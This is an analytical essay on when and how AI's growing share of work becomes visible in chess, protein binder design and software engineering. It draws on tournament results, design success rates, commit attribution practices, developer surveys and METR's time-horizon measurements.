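By November 2013, engines alone had nearly caught up with the human-engine teams of 2007 and 2008. A team in 2013 would have had the newer engines too, so this doesn't show that people had stopped contributing. But sponsors held no comparable freestyle tournaments between 2008 and early 2014, so there were no such teams to measure. When freestyle returned in 2014, a preliminary analysis by Regan and colleagues suggested that teams might no longer play better than engines alone.

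The economist Tyler Cowen had held up freestyle chess as a model of how people and computers would work together. In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), he listed four ways in which a person could still help:

- directing the engine's search towards promising moves
- noticing where several engines disagree and having them look more closely
- deciding when to spend more time on a move
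- setting traps based on the opponent's prepared openings

Most of these become harder as engines improve. The second lasts longest, but serious disagreements between better engines are harder to find, and it is harder to know which engine to trust.

Cowen also pointed out that whether people add anything depends on the time available. In games that last a minute or less, people had added nothing for some time. In 90-minute games, the best teams were still ahead around 2008, but some players on a computer chess forum thought that lead had ended by 2013. With a day for each move, people still helped. So the date when people stopped adding anything varied with the time limit, even though the rules for moving the pieces were the same.

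The blogger Gwern Branwen dated the end earlier. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) quotes him as saying that the era of human-engine teams "lasted barely a decade" and would have been shorter if research on computer chess had continued at full strength after Deep Blue. He also thought that the lack of freestyle tournaments had made the era look longer. His decade roughly matches 1998 to 2008, but 2008 is when the main tournaments ended, and teams still did better in the measurements from 2007 and 2008.

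A later Marginal Revolution post, *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers*, describes how choosing between engines became useful again once they played in very different ways. People used to make this choice, but software now does. Researchers combined up to ten versions of Google DeepMind's AlphaZero into one system, which played better than AlphaZero alone.

### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines but awards its titles to people. Much like a paper's byline, a title credits the person and leaves out the machine.

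Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that the engines on sale in 1996 were too weak to have much influence on play. Engines later became essential, but he could still win by doing better research than his opponents. In one game, he played a move that was not in the leading book on the opening, and reached an ending that he assessed more accurately than the engines did. In 2017, he beat the reigning Russian champion with a new move that he describes as "human inspired and computer confirmed".

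By 2023, according to Edwards, the new neural-network engines had made such wins almost impossible. In the 32nd final he spent 37 moves forcing an opponent to advance one pawn. His winning plan then required more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed the opponent to claim a draw. He had to try something else, and the game ended in a draw.

Edwards won two games and drew the other 14, but neither win showed much about chess skill. The Spectator Australia attributes one to an opponent's clerical error, and the other came against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Of the 120 games in the final that Edwards didn't play, only one was won in the ordinary way.

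The 33rd final had 17 players and lasted from November 2022 to August 2025. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records that 126 games ended in draws. The only ten wins came after Alexander Dronov, a former champion, died suddenly. The ten players who received those wins had drawn all their other games, so they shared the title.

Winning margins had long been falling. The figures below come from Edwards's account, Tani's report, the official table in ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*, and a tribute, *Alexander Dronov, 1946-2023, three-times World Correspondence Chess Champion*.

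| Final | Winner | Winner's wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | Hans Berliner | 12 |
| 22nd (2005–07) | Alexander Dronov | 7 |
| 29th | Alexander Dronov | 3 |
| 32nd | Jon Edwards | 2 |
| 33rd (2022–25) | ten joint winners | 1 |

Berliner, who later built HiTech, won his title without useful help from a computer. The joint winners of the 33rd final could use engines far stronger than any person. In the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, Uski (2023) joked that 17 versions of Stockfish were playing, and another member replied that he would not be surprised if the only win came from somebody copying a move incorrectly. The list of champions still credits every title to people in the same way.

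The draws don't prove that the people contributed nothing. Avoiding losses might still take skill, and a careless player with the same engines might do worse. Entering an engine without a person would show whether it finished lower, but a championship for people with engines has no such entry.

The ICCF has had trouble finding players for its finals. Only 15 qualified players, instead of 17, were willing to play in the 34th final. Tani proposed postponing the 35th to 2027 because he was not sure of finding enough players. But entries to the ICCF's tournaments for lower titles rose by 6% in 2024, so people have not lost interest in correspondence chess altogether.

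### Why 1997 was a surprise

Deep Blue's victory "shocked the world", according to Persuasion's *Our Deep Blue Obsolescence*. Kasparov, in The New York Review of Books' *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls "astonishment and grief" among people who saw the result as a symbol of humanity's submission to the computer. He adds that others shrugged and were surprised that people could still compete at all, while specialists had a more nuanced view. These are recollections, so they don't show how common each reaction was.

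Misplaced credit can't explain the shock, because nobody had recorded the machines' games as human work. If anything, Kasparov suspected the opposite. According to AI Impacts, he suggested that human players had intervened on Deep Blue's behalf in the second game. Human and machine play later became harder to keep apart. By 2009, a smartphone program could play at a level of about 2,900, and in 2013 FIDE set up a commission against cheating.

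There were also plenty of graded records. The best machines had gone from about 2,200 points in 1981 to 2,552 in 1988, or 50 points a year. At that pace, they would have reached 2,800, roughly Kasparov's level, in 1993, four years before he lost a match to one. The 1996 match was another warning. The machine's score of 2 out of 6 corresponds to a gap of only about 120 points, which a machine gaining 50 points a year would close in two and a half years.

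Experts disagreed about whether deeper search would keep improving chess programs, and a good record of past progress could not settle the question. In 1990, Berliner and colleagues concluded from experiments that deeper search, without more chess knowledge, would not "in any foreseeable time" produce a world champion. The same year, Deep Thought's builders predicted that deeper search would lead to a rating of 3,400. Regan places Deep Blue between the two forecasts.

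Chess therefore supports the threshold explanation more than the credit explanation. The public followed a yes-or-no question, whether a machine could beat the world champion in a match, and the answer stayed "no" until a single game changed it. This hid the machines' progress only from people who did not follow the ratings. The ratings were public, but most people had no reason to look at them, so a better record would have done little to inform them.

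Correspondence titles are a better example of a credit convention hiding a change. The list of champions does not show that engines went from nearly useless to doing much of the analysis. However, the players know that everyone uses engines, and the tables of results show that draws have come to dominate. The titles have not caused a surprise either, since only people can win them.

A change in the rules could make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose the ICCF had let an engine enter the 33rd final without a human partner, and it had drawn every game except a win against Dronov after his death. It would have shared the title, and newspapers could have reported the first machine world correspondence champion. The list of champions would show a sudden change, even though engines were no stronger than the day before.

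## Protein design

Protein design is a better test than chess of the idea that automation is gradual but doesn't appear so in the record. Designing a protein involves several distinct steps, which software took over at different times, whereas in an ordinary game of chess a machine plays either every move or none.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Structure prediction means working out that shape from the protein's sequence, which is the order of its amino acids. Protein design goes the other way, from a task to a shape to a sequence that should fold into that shape. Most of the results below concern binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target, such as part of a virus. Many drugs work by attaching to a target in this way.

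### The steps and who does them

A binder campaign usually has seven steps:

1. Choose a target and the place on it where the binder should attach.
2. Generate a backbone, which is the path the chain takes through space.
3. Choose a sequence that should fold into that backbone.
4. Predict the structures of the designs and discard the unpromising ones.
5. Make the proteins.
6. Test whether they bind.
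7. Use the results to revise the designs.

The last column below follows Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, a report from Anthropic.

| Step | Rosetta period, to about 2021 | After RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN, 2022–24 | Claude's campaigns, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and site | people | people | people chose the target, Claude the site |
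| Backbone | people and Rosetta, often from a library of known shapes | RFdiffusion | ten open-source generators, run by Claude |
| Sequence | Rosetta | ProteinMPNN | mostly a version of ProteinMPNN, run by Claude |
| Filter | Rosetta's energy scores and people's judgment | AlphaFold 2, with people setting the limits | Claude, using three prediction models |
| Make | laboratory staff | laboratory staff | two contract laboratories |
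| Test | laboratory staff | laboratory staff | two contract laboratories |
| Revise | people | people, if one round wasn't enough | no second round |

David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington began developing Rosetta in the late 1990s. The program estimates the energy of an arrangement of atoms, tries many small changes and tends to keep those that lower the energy, because proteins usually settle into low-energy shapes. The same laboratory published RFdiffusion in 2023, which was trained on known structures instead. It starts with random positions and gradually removes the noise until a backbone remains, much as an image generator produces a picture. ProteinMPNN, published in 2022, then proposes amino acids for the backbone. BindCraft, from 2024, merges much of steps 2 to 4 by running AlphaFold 2 in reverse, adjusting a sequence until AlphaFold predicts that the protein will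 attach to the target.

Software was therefore doing most of the calculation in steps 2 to 4 before anyone called it AI. Learned models then replaced the older calculations, but people still chose the tools, set the limits and picked the designs to order. Counting steps leaves out this work because it happens between them. Shanehsazzadeh lists decisions such as which part of the target to model, how strictly to filter and whether another round of redesign is worth the computation. These decisions passed from people to AI in 2025 and 2026.

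### How many designs it takes to find a binder

The share of tested designs that bind is a natural graded measure of progress. In 2011, Sarel Fleishman and colleagues in Baker's laboratory used Rosetta to design binders for an influenza protein. Two of the 88 designs they tested bound, but both needed further mutations to bind tightly. Later campaigns tested far more designs. Shanehsazzadeh estimates that early campaigns tested 10,000 to 100,000 designs and that recent ones tested tens to hundreds.

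The newer figures come from many models. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that 88% of its AlphaProteo system's designs for one viral protein bound to it, the system's best result. *Latent-X* (2025) tested 30 to 100 designs per target and found binders for every target. Antibodies have been harder to design, partly because they bind with flexible loops. The review *Nanobodies in biomedicine* lists Chai-2 among eight newer tools with fairly high success rates for nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments.

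| Designs | What counted as success | Share that succeeded | Tests per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosetta, influenza, 2011 | detectable binding | 2% | 44 |
| RFdiffusion, 2023 | at least half the signal of a known binder | 19% | 5 |
| AlphaProteo, 2024 | confirmed binding, on seven of eight targets | 9–88% | 1–11 |
| BindCraft, 2024 | measurable binding | 10–100%, average 46% | 2 |
| *Latent-X* mini-binders, 2025 | measured binding | 10–64% | 2–10 |
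| Chai-2 antibodies, 2025 | measured binding | about 16% | 6 |
| Claude, 15 targets, August 2026 | a binding signal at one or both laboratories, under a fixed rule | 27% | 4 |
| Claude, scorpion toxins, October 2026 | binding at both laboratories, above a set strength, with no binding to an unrelated protein | 8% | 12 |

These rows don't form a trend line, because the teams chose different targets and set different thresholds for success. The choice of target matters most, since an easier or harder protein can by itself make a model look better or worse. In Claude's August campaigns, 72 of 90 designs bound one target and none of 90 bound another.

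Even so, the fall from thousands of tests to a handful is too large for target choice to explain. RFdiffusion's developers put its success rate at roughly a hundred times that of their Rosetta designs for the same targets. This gain came from several improvements whose effects multiply. In separate work, Baker's laboratory found that adding AlphaFold 2 as a filter raised success rates almost tenfold, so another tenfold gain from better backbones and sequences would account for the rest.

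Gains like these can look sudden to a small laboratory. Suppose it can afford to test 96 designs. If one design in 1,000 works, the laboratory has a 9% chance of finding a binder. At one in 100 the chance is 62%, and at one in ten it is almost 100%. Two tenfold improvements turn probable failure into near-certain success, except on targets for which no design works.

### AlphaFold 2 and the 2020 prediction contest

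The best candidate for a real jump in this field was in predicting protein structures, not designing proteins. Since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has given teams the sequences of proteins and asked them to predict the structures, which laboratories have determined but not yet published. Its main score, from 0 to 100, measures how much of the predicted chain lies close to its true position.

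In the protein structure prediction contest CASP, the best team's median score on the hardest proteins stayed at around 40 or below from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold raised it to about 59 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 raised it to 87 at CASP14 in 2020. Across all the proteins that year, AlphaFold 2's median was about 92, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods.

Credit conventions can't explain this rise, since the contest lists each team's results under its own name. A threshold can't explain it either, because partly correct predictions also earn points. The size of the 2020 discontinuity depends heavily on which earlier trend is used. If the best score rose from 40 in 2006 to 59 in 2018, the earlier rate was 1.6 points a year. On that trend, the 28-point gain in 2020 was a discontinuity of about 16 years by the AI Impacts formula, which counts as moderate. If the trend starts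 in 2016, the earlier rate was 9.5 points a year and the discontinuity was only about one year.

The second trend rests on only two contests, but the first fits a slope to a decade with hardly any progress. It seems more accurate to say that progress sped up abruptly in 2018 and stayed fast in 2020. This was a real jump in capability compared with the decade before, and a better record of the earlier contests would not have made it predictable. The 2018 score did give attentive readers two years' notice of the 2020 score.

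AlphaFold 2 designed nothing at CASP. Its effect on design came afterwards, when it became a filter and then the engine inside BindCraft.

### The Virtual Lab

In July 2025, *Nature* published a study in which a team of AI agents redesigned nanobodies to attach to new variants of the COVID-19 virus. According to Stanford University (2025), a person gave a scientific challenge to an AI "principal investigator", which identified the specialist agents it needed. The agents then held meetings in which a critic agent checked for mistakes.

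In *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), the agents chose to mutate four known nanobodies rather than design proteins from scratch, which let them skip the backbone step. One model scored how plausible each mutated sequence was, AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how it would sit against the virus, and Rosetta estimated how strongly it would bind. The agents combined the three results into one score and picked 92 designs.

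The biochemist John Pak's laboratory made and tested the 92 designs. More than 90% came out as soluble proteins, which shows only that the mutations hadn't ruined them. Two gained the ability to bind recent variants. One bound two of them and still bound the original virus strongly, and the other bound one that its parent could not. Two in 92 is about the same success rate as in the 2011 influenza work, but the tasks were too different for this to show a lack of progress.

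CZ Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food* says that people wrote about 1% of the words in the agents' discussions and offered guidance "at key moments". The 1% figure has the usual problem with percentage splits, and it leaves out the hours people spent in the lab. James Zou, who led the work with Pak, called it the first case of autonomous agents solving a challenging research problem "from start to finish". That is a fair description of the computational work, except that people gave guidance. Kim and colleagues go further in their abstract by crediting the system with validating the nanobodies experimentally, though they later note that people did the laboratory experiments.

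### Claude's campaigns against 15 targets

Anthropic's August 2026 study went much further. Two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, designed binders in campaigns of 24 to 48 hours. They researched each target, chose where the binder should attach, installed and ran the design software, and returned 30 ranked designs per target. One target clumped together in the tests and gave no usable results. For the other 15 targets, 354 of the 1,320 designs bound, with at least one success against 14 of the targets. The first-ranked designs did best, with 49% binding.

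Shanehsazzadeh writes that Claude worked "without human input into any design decision". People chose the targets, paid for the computing, placed the orders and interpreted the data. During a campaign, the operator approved access requests that had no scientific content and restarted crashed sessions.

But people had already made many decisions in general form. Every agent worked from a prompt of about 16,000 words, which set out the stages of a campaign, the tools for each stage and the score for ranking designs, and required Claude to use seven particular backbone generators. About a third of the prompt was scientific guidance. The rest covered such things as budgeting, delegating and checking results, and people had revised these parts over several test campaigns until Claude could run reliably for two days. Horsman (2026) argues in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's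 Kind of the Point* that Claude was coordinating specialist models that protein designers already used every day, and had not suddenly learned protein physics. He thinks the prompt may be the most interesting part of the release.

It is harder to say whether Claude beat human experts. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) compares Claude's success rates of 22% to 35% with a typical 10% to 15%, but rates can vary from zero to 80% depending on the target, so averages over different targets mean little. The better comparison is with open contests that Adaptyv Bio, one of the two testing laboratories, had run on six of the same targets. Claude's success rate was clearly higher on four and about the same on two. For the protein RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 contest entries. Claude's best RBX1 design bound about 11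 times more tightly than the contest winner when Adaptyv tested them side by side.

Shanehsazzadeh acknowledges that the contests were not a fair comparison. They included entries from non-experts, and teams of AI agents competed in one of them. Claude's reading list contained reports or results from four of the six contests. Anthropic did not run a campaign in which experts had the same tools and budget, and Shanehsazzadeh does not claim that experts would have done worse.

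### Seventeen binders for scorpion toxins

The second study, *Citrini Therapeutics* (Citrini, 2026), describes how five members of an investment research firm, three of them with no scientific background, set themselves the goal of designing a new molecule on a budget of $200,000. Public Claude models refused the request on biosecurity grounds, so the team worked at Anthropic's offices with an internal research model.

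Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026) reports that Claude worked from one prompt and four follow-ups, and that the laboratories tested 211 designs, of which 17 met the criteria. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, adds that Claude generated 318,484 candidates in 64 hours and selected 180, and that researchers then used the model to add another 31.

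The 8% success rate reflects a stricter standard than August's 27%, because a design now had to bind consistently at both laboratories and pass two further tests. People had also made the task harder. Zhao Ying (2026), on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that the team wanted a single protein that could bind all five toxins and tried to design one even though Claude warned that this was unlikely to work. InternetUA reports that none of the multi-toxin designs qualified, while 11 of the 60 single-toxin designs (18%) did. The team's decision to try multi-toxin designs therefore lowered the overall success rate.

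Citrini describes the team's involvement as limited to "reviewing the outputs and (mostly) gentle encouragement", which leaves out the preparation. The team chose the problem after considering several others, including rare childhood diseases and protection against ticks. It also spent a lot of time working with Anthropic's staff on the prompt, which Zhao says ran to about 35 pages. A headline about five amateurs designing a protein understates what both the experts and Claude contributed.

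Claude took on some work that people had done in August. Under human supervision, it emailed scientists at Twist Bioscience, the other testing laboratory, to ask whether they could make certain designs, and changed its plans to fit their answers. Citrini also used Claude to interpret the results.

### Who got the credit

Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Baker "for computational protein design", and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the other half "for protein structure prediction". At most three people can share a science prize, so most of the human contributors are left out too. Shaastra, a science magazine, notes that 34 researchers worked on the AlphaFold 2 paper. The prize honoured people for building the tools, and that credit would be correct even if the tools later did all the designing.

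Papers and announcements have divided credit in several ways:

| Work | How it describes the designer | Authors named |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProteo, 2024 | a company's AI system, with "our" binders | people |
| *NanoDeNovo*, 2025 | a "semi-automated computational pipeline" | people |
| Virtual Lab, 2025 | "AI agents" | people |
| Claude's August campaigns, 2026 | Claude, working autonomously | "Claude Science", then Shanehsazzadeh |

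Anthropic could put an AI product first on its August byline because it published the report itself. The Virtual Lab's title in *Nature* says that the AI agents design the nanobodies, while the byline lists five people. Readers would attribute the work to AI or to people depending on whether they read only titles or only bylines.

The labels did not reliably track how much of the work was automated. By 2023, learned models could handle the backbone, sequence and filtering steps, but the term "computational design" was still common, and it had never indicated how much a person did. By 2026, "designed by AI" could mean that a scientist had run AlphaProteo or that Claude had run an entire campaign. "Semi-automated" is more informative than either term, though it doesn't show which steps were automated. A reader couldn't reconstruct the table of steps from any of these labels, although these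 few examples can't establish how the whole field's vocabulary changed.

News coverage tended to overstate the result. Pharmaphorum's headline, *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*, makes a claim that Shanehsazzadeh avoided. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts on some* is more careful. Both headlines credit Claude and omit the generators, although a version of ProteinMPNN chose the sequences for 88% of the tested designs. A record with only "human" and "AI" as entries also fails to separate one AI system's work from another's.

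### The three dates and the laboratory

AI was a useful aid to protein design by about 2022, or decades earlier if Rosetta counts as AI. By 2023, people working with AI did better than either alone, because experts using RFdiffusion far outperformed experts using Rosetta, and no AI system could yet run a design campaign on its own.

Nobody has shown that people no longer add anything. That would require comparing Claude alone with Claude plus experts who could overrule it, on the same total budget. Experts might well have helped with the August failures. Claude's confidence scores gave little warning that all 90 designs for one target would fail. A specialist who knew that protein might have tried another approach, but might also have trusted the same scores.

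Pinching (2026), in *Carterra supports AI‑designed protein study with HT-SPR platforms*, reports that Claude produced working binders in days instead of weeks or months, which shifted the bottleneck to laboratory testing. Twist Bioscience's *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders* reports that the company tested 1,260 designs in less than three weeks. If a specialist used to spend eight weeks on design before three weeks of testing, cutting design to two days reduces the total from 77 days to 23, and making design instant would save only two more days.

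Machines already do much of the testing. Adaptyv Bio calls its facility an automated wet lab and expects AI systems to send it thousands of designs and learn from the results. Proteins have also become easier to make. Wilke (2026), in *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?*, quotes Adaptyv as reporting that 95% of Claude's designs could be produced, which Adaptyv says would have been impressive three years earlier. But the August tests also needed judgment, because some control proteins failed to appear and 14 designs on which the two laboratories disagreed had to be reviewed individually.

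A closed loop is possible for narrower work. In 2024, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison described SAMPLE, in which AI agents chose enzyme variants, a robotic laboratory made and tested them, and the agents used the results to choose the next batch. The enzymes became at least 12°C more heat-tolerant. But SAMPLE only recombined pieces that people had prepared in advance, and it measured a single property. In its August campaigns, Claude had a much wider choice of designs but no chance to learn from test results.

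Whether the need for laboratory work prevents full autonomy therefore depends on where the job ends. If it ends with a ranked list of designs for a stated target, Claude reached full autonomy in August 2026, working from a long human-written prompt. If it ends with a protein that a laboratory has shown to bind, people still do essential work, though an AI with a budget could buy that work as a service. If it ends with an antivenom, even the 17 successful designs are at an early stage, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identifies 17 Scorpion Toxin Binders From Claude Designs* (2026) reports that none has been shown to neutralise venom.

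## Coding

Programmers can write, run and test their work on one computer, without waiting for a laboratory as protein designers must. They also keep unusually full records. Most teams use Git, a program that stores every saved change with a name and a date. Even if AI took over coding step by step, these records might not show it, because the names in them mostly belong to people. Tests that researchers run separately show AI's progress much better.

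### From single lines to whole tasks

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) divides AI coding tools into three generations: autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents. Autocomplete became well known in June 2021, when GitHub previewed Copilot, which suggested the rest of a line or a short function that the programmer could accept by pressing a key. From late 2022, programmers could also ask ChatGPT for a whole function and paste it in. Interactive agents such as Claude Code, which Anthropic released in February 2025, edit several files and run tests while the programmer directs them. Autonomous agents take a written task and return a finished change. OpenAI and GitHub each launched one in May 2025.

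| Stage | Available from | What the programmer does | Usual credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 2021 | writes the code and accepts or rejects suggestions | programmer alone |
| Chatbots | late 2022 | asks for a function and fits it into the program | programmer alone |
| Interactive agents | 2024–25 | directs the work and checks it along the way | programmer, sometimes with the AI as co-author |
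| Autonomous agents | 2025 | sets the task and reviews the result | programmer, or the agent with the programmer as co-author |

Firms can reach these stages well after the launch dates. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that was keen on AI and did not limit its programmers' spending on it. The company's Claude Code logs begin in July 2025, and its in-house agents arrived only shortly before April 2026.

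### The name on a commit

Git takes the author's name for each commit, or saved set of changes, from the settings on the computer that makes it. If Claude writes and commits 500 lines on a programmer's laptop, Git names the programmer as the author unless somebody has changed the settings. This default has much the same effect as the rule journals wrote to keep AI off the byline.

A programmer can add optional lines at the end of a commit message. GitHub shows anyone named in a "Co-authored-by" line beside the author. Claude Code adds such a line for itself, though users can switch this off. Autocomplete normally leaves no record. When GitHub's autonomous agent writes a commit, the agent is listed as the author and the person who set the task as the co-author. The Linux kernel project asks contributors to name AI tools in an "Assisted-by" line. It reserves "Signed-off-by" for people, because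 that line certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. The two lines separate help from accountability, as journals try to do, but they can be counted with a simple search.

These lines are optional, so counting them and similar traces gives only a minimum for AI use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests, or proposed changes to a shared project, in 2,135 open-source projects from AI developers and other large organisations. The share of pull requests with traceable AI use rose from zero in the first quarter of 2024 to 17% by the end of the period studied.

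That zero can't mean nobody was using AI, since Copilot had been on sale for more than a year. Daniotti and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, avoided the problem by training a classifier to recognise AI-written code and applying it to more than 30 million Python commits. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, they estimated that AI supported about a third of new functions in the United States by the end of 2024. A classifier can misclassify tidy human code as AI-written, but it is hard to believe that such errors account for the whole third.

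Nobody seems to have directly measured what share of AI-written changes are labeled, because that requires knowing how many AI-written changes there are. If AI helped with half of the recent pull requests in those open-source projects, about one in three of the AI-assisted requests contained a trace of that help.

The company that He and colleagues studied kept a better record because it had its own "created-by-ai" label for pull requests. The label was rare before June 2025 and covered about 90% of pull requests by April 2026, and anyone inside the company could follow the rise month by month. But the label records only yes or no, and at 90% it can show little of any further decline in the work people do.

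A person's name on a change also doesn't show that a second person read it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people and AI together closed without an explicit review. The evidence from *Comprehension Audits* is more mixed. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI. The rate for AI pull requests was typically eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after the analysis adjusted for who was contributing. The review rate for "fleet operators" fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% before they had agents.

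### Share of code and share of work

Suppose a programmer finishes ten changes in a 40-hour week. AI wrote 900 of their 1,000 lines. She accepted 20 of the 60 suggestions her tools offered. Four of the ten changes went into the product exactly as AI wrote them. She read three of these closely first, but she handed the fourth, which would have taken her two hours, to AI and didn't check the result.

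| Measure | Result for the week |
|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | 90% |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 33% |
| Share of changes merged without edits | 40% |
| Share of work fully delegated | 5% |

A company could truthfully announce any of these figures. The first counts only lines of code, so it leaves out work such as deciding what to build or finding out why a customer's program crashed. The acceptance rate can fall just because the tool makes more suggestions. A change that merges without edits may still have taken somebody an hour to read.

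Published figures are often hard to place in this table. In April 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that well over 30% of the code checked in at Google involved people accepting AI's suggestions, which could mean that AI wrote all of that code or only parts of it. Anthropic has said that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, but on Anthropic's own scale, Claude led only 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026 and did no measured part of it fully autonomously.

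Anthropic's 2025 survey of its staff shows the same gap. Employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work and a productivity gain of 50%, but most said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. The questionnaire, *Claude at Work Survey*, offers five bands of 20 percentage points each for a question about delegation a year ahead. If the question about the present used the same bands, "0–20%" was the lowest answer available and could mean that employees could fully delegate anywhere from none of their work to almost a fifth.

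The staff also said that 27% of their work with Claude, such as building a handy dashboard, was work nobody would have done otherwise. That is roughly a sixth of all their work. AI's share of the code can therefore grow because people make more things, even if no human step disappears.

These are people's own estimates, and such estimates are often poor. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed another staff survey, which Anthropic had used in a February 2026 risk report, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way the survey framed them. Reporters can also misstate such figures. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* describes a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, in which 33% thought AI could handle 30–60% of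 their tasks, 14% said 60–90% and about 4% said all of them. So about half thought AI could handle at least 30% of their tasks, which is a much weaker claim than the headline's.

Low delegation may also reflect what programmers want. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, classified the answers of 448 Microsoft developers on a five-level scale:

1. The developer does everything.
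2. AI suggests, and the developer decides and writes.
3. AI does the work, but nothing takes effect until the developer signs off.
4. AI decides and acts unless the developer stops it.
5. AI decides and acts alone.

Most developers surveyed accepted AI producing work under their oversight. At level 3, AI could write every line of a company's code without anyone fully delegating a task. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI act on it, and acceptance was also low for design and for work with other people. The survey asked what people wanted over the next one to three years, not what AI could do, and only 448 of the 8,000 developers invited gave usable answers. But it gives forecasters reason to be careful with delegation figures, because better models can remove a technical limit but may not change what developers want.

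### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is the best-known public measure of coding ability. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it in March 2025 as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR finds it as follows:

1. Skilled people try each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
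2. An AI agent tries each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

If t is the human time, h the horizon and k a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

The horizon measures difficulty. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't need to work for two hours, and usually finishes much sooner than a person would. The figures below are for one set of tasks, most of them from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

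| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* time horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days for a person, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

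Programmers may delegate little to a model with a long 50% horizon, because it fails half its attempts at tasks of that length. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only 70 minutes. Those two points give a k of about 0.6, and on the same curve the model would be 95% reliable only on tasks of about five minutes. The five-minute figure is an extrapolation, since METR would need many more very short tasks to measure horizons at such high reliability and doesn't report them. Still, a programmer who checks a model's work until it is 95% reliable could have delegated little to Opus 4.6, even though it could often do a day's work.

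The average also doesn't show which tasks fail. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. A programmer who could tell in advance which tasks GPT-5 always completes could safely delegate them.

### Why the task sets limit comparison

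Going from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 takes about 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. Doubling every 3.6 months over the same period would have given 47 hours. The figures don't fit on one curve, because the 27-hour figure comes from harder tasks and the pace may not have been constant.

Even a modest change of tasks can alter the trend. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the models behind the two estimates were the same. The estimated horizon fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5. The enlarged set contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had been timed on only five of them. The 95% range for Opus 4.5's horizon ran from just under three hours to just over twelve. METR later warned that measurements above 16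 hours on that set were unreliable, so it needed new tasks.

The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks that take a person two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model that improved steadily would seem to leap through the range between two and 30 minutes.

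The growth rate looks more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter and could distort the doubling time too.

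METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because each is self-contained and a program can usually score the result. The people METR times know about as much about the project as a new freelancer would, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do what an employee who knows the code well does in a day. METR found that AI did much worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update included tasks requiring judgment, such as designing new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful.

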